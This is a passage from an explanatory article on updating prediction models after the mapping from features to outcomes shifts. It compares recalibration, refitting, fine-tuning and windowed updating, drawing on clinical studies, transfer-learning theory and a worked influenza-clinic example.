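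### Recalibrating or refitting

With many features, there are too few target patients to estimate a separate share for each combination. Medical statisticians often start from an existing logistic regression, a model in which the logarithm of the odds (the logit) is a weighted sum of the features. They can update it in three ways, from the simplest to the most demanding:

1. Adjust only the intercept, which adds the same number to every patient's logit.
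2. Adjust the intercept and the slope, which also stretches or shrinks all the logits by a common factor.
3. Refit the model, which estimates a new weight for every feature.

The first two are forms of recalibration and use the equation

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

with b fixed at 1 if only the intercept changes. Adjusting the intercept multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, so it can repair label shift exactly. Adjusting the slope as well can repair a model whose risks have become too extreme or not extreme enough. The table shows what both would do in the changed clinic with unlimited target labels.

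| | True share with influenza | Old model | New intercept | New intercept and slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 30% | 80% | 34% | 30% |
| No fever and cough | 10% | 10% | 1% | 10% |

A new intercept alone can correct the diagnosis, but it makes the predicted risk of influenza far too low for the other patients. A new intercept of −1.37 and a slope of 0.38 correct both probabilities, but only because the example has two kinds of patient. If a third group, with a different symptom, also had an old risk of 80% and still does, recalibration would wrongly give these patients 30% too, because it assigns the same new risk to all patients with the same old risk. Only new weights for individual features can give the two groups different risks.

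*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* likewise advises that researchers may have to re-estimate individual effects that differ between populations. According to the systematic review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, recalibration often works about as well as more extensive updates if the old model still ranks patients well. If the ranking has to improve, a more extensive update may be needed.

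Refitting, however, needs more labels. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) measured how many more in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*. They built a score from American high-school students' 2015 survey data, using 14 answers per student to estimate the probability that the student reported a suicide attempt in the past year. They then updated it with between 250 and 4,000 labelled answers from each of four later surveys, repeating every update 50 times.

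Refitting with 250 labels was worse than leaving the score alone, lowering the AUC by about 0.04 from about 0.86. The number of labels overstates how much information the sample contained, because a typical sample of 250 included only 19 to 27 students who reported an attempt. Adjusting the intercept gave better results than refitting in all 50 repetitions for every survey.

The next table shows how often each score was "closely calibrated" after being updated with 1,000 labels. The researchers defined this as an intercept error of at most 0.1 and a slope between 0.9 and 1.1.

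| | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New intercept | 88% | 80% | 84% | 76% |
| New intercept and slope | 84% | 76% | 72% | 66% |
| Refitted | 22% | 54% | 68% | 70% |

With 2,000 labels, the figure for the new intercept rose to between 92% and 100%. But in 2021 the old score was already well calibrated, and small updates mostly added noise.

The mapping seems to have changed in these surveys. In 2017, for example, changes in the students' other answers would have raised the average risk by 0.4 percentage points, but a change in the mapping lowered it by about 1.6 points. The change was mild and affected the whole range of risks in much the same way, and a new intercept can correct that kind of change. The study is therefore good evidence against refitting with a few hundred labels, but weaker evidence that a new intercept would be enough after a second infection or a new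 definition.

Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, found the same problem with small samples. Their model predicts whether patients with COPD will die within five years. For 235 patients in North East England, the old model had an AUC of 0.79. A new model trained only on those patients had an AUC of 0.73 and a calibration slope of 0.29 instead of the ideal 1, so its predictions were much too extreme. A new model trained on 10,907 target patients from across England ranked patients as well as the old one and was better calibrated.

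Some methods compromise between recalibrating and refitting. Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues (2004), in *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models*, recommend refitting only when the sample is relatively large, and then shrinking the refitted weights towards their recalibrated values. This is the same weighting problem as before, applied to a feature's effect instead of the share with influenza.

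### What source data are worth in theory

Learning theorists ask how many target labels a large source sample can replace. *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, by Cai and Wei, answers this for posterior drift, where the mapping changes and the features have nearly the same distribution. Ignoring constant factors, the lowest average excess error that any method can guarantee is

(m + n_T)^(−β(1 + α) / (2β + d)), where m = n_S^((2β + d) / (2γβ + d))

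The terms are:

- n_S and n_T, the numbers of labelled source and target cases.
- d, the number of features.
- β, which is between 0 and 1 and is higher if target probabilities change more smoothly with the features.
- α, which is higher if fewer target cases have a probability close to one half.
- γ, the relative signal exponent, which is higher if source labels are less informative.

The exponent γ compares how far the two probabilities are from one half:

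|P_S(Y=1|x) − ½| ≥ C × |P_T(Y=1|x) − ½|^γ

For example, if γ is 2 and the constant C is 1, the source probability may be as low as 51% where the target probability is 60%, so the source labels may only slightly favor the class that is more likely in the target.

Here m is the effective size of the source sample, measured in target cases. If γ is 1, it equals n_S. With γ = 2, β = 1 and two features, it is n_S^(2/3), so 1,000 source cases are equivalent to about 100 target cases, and a million to about 10,000. If α is also 1, the excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(m + n_T). Adding 1,000 source cases to 20 target cases would then reduce the error by a factor of about 2.4. *A Computationally Efficient Classification Algorithm in Posterior Drift Model* (Liu, Li and Shang, 2020) extends the result to source mappings that are also smooth, where the rate depends on which of the two mappings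 is smoother.

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, compare the classifiers' errors instead of the probabilities. They call ρ a transfer exponent if every classifier h under consideration satisfies

C × (excess error of h in the source) ≥ (excess error of h in the target)^ρ

so that any classifier that is nearly optimal in the source must also be good in the target. When the labels have little noise, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the best rate is

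min{(D/n_S)^(1/ρ), D/n_T}

where D is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifiers are. Apart from constants, someone who knew which sample was more informative could reach this rate by training on it alone, just as the best weight for the clinics did little better than the better sample.

The exponent can be below 1, which means that source cases are worth more than target cases. This can happen if the source has cleaner labels, such as laboratory results, or more cases near the boundary between the labels. The exponent also depends on the direction of transfer, so moving a model from hospital A to hospital B may be easier than moving one from B to A.

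Both theories assume that the best decision is the same for source and target. Cai and Wei require the two probabilities to be on the same side of one half for every x. In their example of crowdsourcing, members of the public label images less accurately than experts, but if they are right more than half the time, their most common answer is still correct.

The changed clinic violates this assumption for patients with fever and cough. It also has no transfer exponent, because the old rule has an excess error of 0 in the source and 0.28 in the target, and no finite C and ρ make C × 0 at least 0.28^ρ. Applying either formula to 1,000 source patients would give a reassuring number that is not valid for this clinic. The assumption would hold if the share with influenza had fallen only to 60%.

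### When source data do harm

Negative transfer occurs when a model trained with source data does worse in the target than one trained on target data alone. For example, pooling the two clinics produces a model with an excess error of 28 percentage points. A model trained on only the 20 target patients would make the wrong choice about 3% of the time if it settled ties by tossing a coin, so its excess error would average about 1 point.

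The simplest protection is to set aside some labelled target cases, train several candidate models without them, and choose the model that makes the fewest errors on the cases set aside. The candidates should include the unchanged old model and a model trained only on target data. In the changed clinic, ten patients with fever and cough are usually enough both to detect the change and to reject the old rule.

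This check can fail to distinguish between similarly accurate models. If two models disagree about ten of 100 held-out patients and one is right about six of the ten, chance could easily explain the difference. Choosing the worse model usually adds little error, but it can lose the benefit of a very good source model. Hanneke and Kpotufe note that choosing by held-out errors can leave an excess error of around 1/√n_T, far above what plentiful and relevant source data could achieve.

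They therefore propose keeping the source model unless its error on the labelled target sample is clearly higher than that of a model trained on that sample. They prove that, even if the two populations have different best classifiers, the excess error is then at most about the smaller of two quantities:

Source: excess error of the best source classifier in the target + a term that shrinks with n_S

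Target: a term that shrinks with n_T

For the changed clinic, the first quantity approaches 0.28 with more source data, and the second approaches zero with more target data. The rule can still keep a bad source model when there are too few target labels to detect the problem.

Held-out cases stop being a fair test if researchers keep adjusting a model until it does well on them. Ma and colleagues recommend reserving one current sample to check the old score and a second to evaluate a refitted score. With only 20 labels, this leaves few for refitting. Cross-validation leaves more by splitting the labels into several parts and holding out each part in turn, so that every case is used for both training and testing.

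### Fine-tuning and examples in context

Neural networks are usually too large to train from scratch on a few target cases, so fine-tuning starts from the parameters learned on the source and continues training on target labels. Kouw and Loog describe spam filters that work this way, starting with mail from many people and gradually adapting to one user.

The number of steps then has much the same role as the weight w. Suppose a model stores a separate logit for patients with fever and cough, and each training step changes it by the observed share with influenza minus the predicted share. Starting from 80%, and with 30% observed in the target, the prediction changes as follows:

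| Training steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted share with influenza | 80% | 71% | 62% | 54% | 48% | 34% |

Stopping after three steps would leave the old diagnosis in place. Continuing longer brings the prediction close to 30%, which is correct in this example. If the mapping had hardly changed, though, continuing that long would fit the noise in a small sample. Held-out target cases can help determine when to stop.

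Most networks share parameters across groups, so correcting predictions for some patients also affects predictions for others. If all the labelled target patients had fever and cough, and fine-tuning could change only the intercept, fitting their 30% risk would lower the predicted risk for the remaining patients from 10% to about 1%. Labels from groups whose mapping has not changed are therefore useful too.

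*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) offers some evidence that a model can adapt to a changed mapping with very few target labels. Its models represent each row of a table as an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces from text. The embeddings alone did not reliably make models more robust to the change, but models trained on them adapted well with as few as 32 labelled target cases.

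Labelled cases can also go directly into a model's input. A tabular foundation model takes a table of labelled cases and a new case, and predicts the new case's label without changing its own parameters. A language model can do the same with cases written as text. If the input mixes 1,000 source patients with 20 target patients and doesn't show which are which, even a perfect model should estimate about 79% for patients with fever and cough.

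Adding the clinic as a column lets the model treat the two groups differently. How much it relies on the 20 target rows then depends on how much groups differed in the data it learned from, much as the earlier estimate depended on the typical gap between clinics. If those differences were mostly small, its estimate may stay too close to 80%. Leaving the source patients out of the input avoids this, but loses any information they could provide about patients whose mapping hasn't changed.

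### Choosing which cases to label

When only a few target cases can be labelled, it makes sense to choose them from groups that are common in the target and whose diagnosis a plausible change could reverse. In the Puerto Rico experiment, labelling cases from the most affected group worked better than labelling at random, although finding that group requires some random labels.

Uneven labelling can also distort recalibration. Suppose the changed clinic confirms 100 diagnoses, 95 of them for patients with fever and cough. Influenza then makes up 29% of the labelled cases, although it affects 24% of all patients. An intercept fitted to these cases would match the wrong overall rate. Weighting the patients with fever and cough by 0.7/0.95 and the others by 0.3/0.05 restores the 24%, but the clinic has to know how it selected the cases. Ma and colleagues make the same point about deliberately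 oversampling people with a rare outcome, which could make refitting more efficient if researchers record the selection probabilities.

Another option is to buy more source labels, if they are cheaper than target labels. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe a procedure that spends equal and growing amounts on source and target labels until either sample is sufficient. Its total cost is close to the lowest possible. To test whether the source sample is sufficient, the procedure checks whether all classifiers that do nearly as well as the best one on the source also agree with it on unlabelled target cases.

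This procedure works if the same classifier is best for both source and target. In the changed clinic, the source data would soon leave only classifiers that follow the old rule, "diagnose influenza if X=1". These classifiers would agree about every target patient, and if source labels were cheap enough, the procedure would stop and return that rule.

### How far back to look

If the mapping keeps changing, even the clinic's own labels go out of date. A common solution is to train the model only on a sliding window of the most recent cases. A short window gives noisy estimates, and a long one includes cases that follow an older mapping.

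Suppose the share of patients with influenza changes by δ with each new patient who has fever and cough. The average over the last k such patients lags behind the current share by about kδ/2, and its variance is about v/k, where v is the variance of a single label. The mean squared error is therefore

v/k + k²δ²/4

which is lowest when

k = (2v/δ²)^(1/3)

If the share falls steadily from 80% to 30% over 1,000 patients, δ is 0.0005. With v at its maximum of 0.25, the best window is about 126 patients, and the typical error is 5.5 points. A window of 20 patients would have a typical error of 11 points, nearly all from noise, and a window of 1,000 would lag by 25 points. If the share changed eight times as fast, the best window would be a quarter as long.

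The best window also depends on how much of the model needs estimating. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) took a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant and updated it every quarter from 2010 to 2015. Each quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths. The table gives the AUC for windows of different lengths. Without updates, the AUC was 0.603.

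| Length of window | New intercept | New intercept and slope | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.605 | 0.601 | 0.570 |
| 2 quarters | 0.605 | 0.602 | 0.588 |
| 4 quarters | 0.607 | 0.606 | 0.594 |
| 8 quarters | 0.608 | 0.607 | 0.602 |

Refitting the model meant estimating 15 numbers and took two years of data to rank patients about as well as the original model, whereas one quarter's data was enough to estimate a new intercept, which is a single number. The death rate fell from 17.8% in the years used to build the model to 13.2% afterwards, so the main change was probably one that a new intercept can correct.

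Schnellinger and colleagues also tried a procedure from Vergouwe (2017) that uses statistical tests to choose between no update, recalibration and refitting. With one quarter of data, it chose refitting in five of its 12 updates. The updated model's predicted probabilities were slightly more accurate overall than those of the model without updates, but its ranking was worse, with an AUC of 0.575. Using longer windows of data largely removed this problem.

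Refitting did better when the change was less uniform. In one simulation in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, a new treatment gradually reached more of the population, depending on age. Average risks were best calibrated under quarterly refitting, a single refit after the treatment arrived, and Bayesian updating, which combines the old estimates with new data. A new treatment changes the outcome for only some patients, so making the same adjustment for every patient cannot correct the mapping.

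More recent data are not always better, either. When Ma and colleagues built a new score from the 2019 survey and applied it to 2021, it underestimated the average risk, whereas the 2015 score was still well calibrated for 2021. The mapping may have changed and then partly changed back, or the difference may be due to chance or to changes in how the survey was run. Similarly, a clinic whose infections return each winter might learn more from last January's patients than from last month's.
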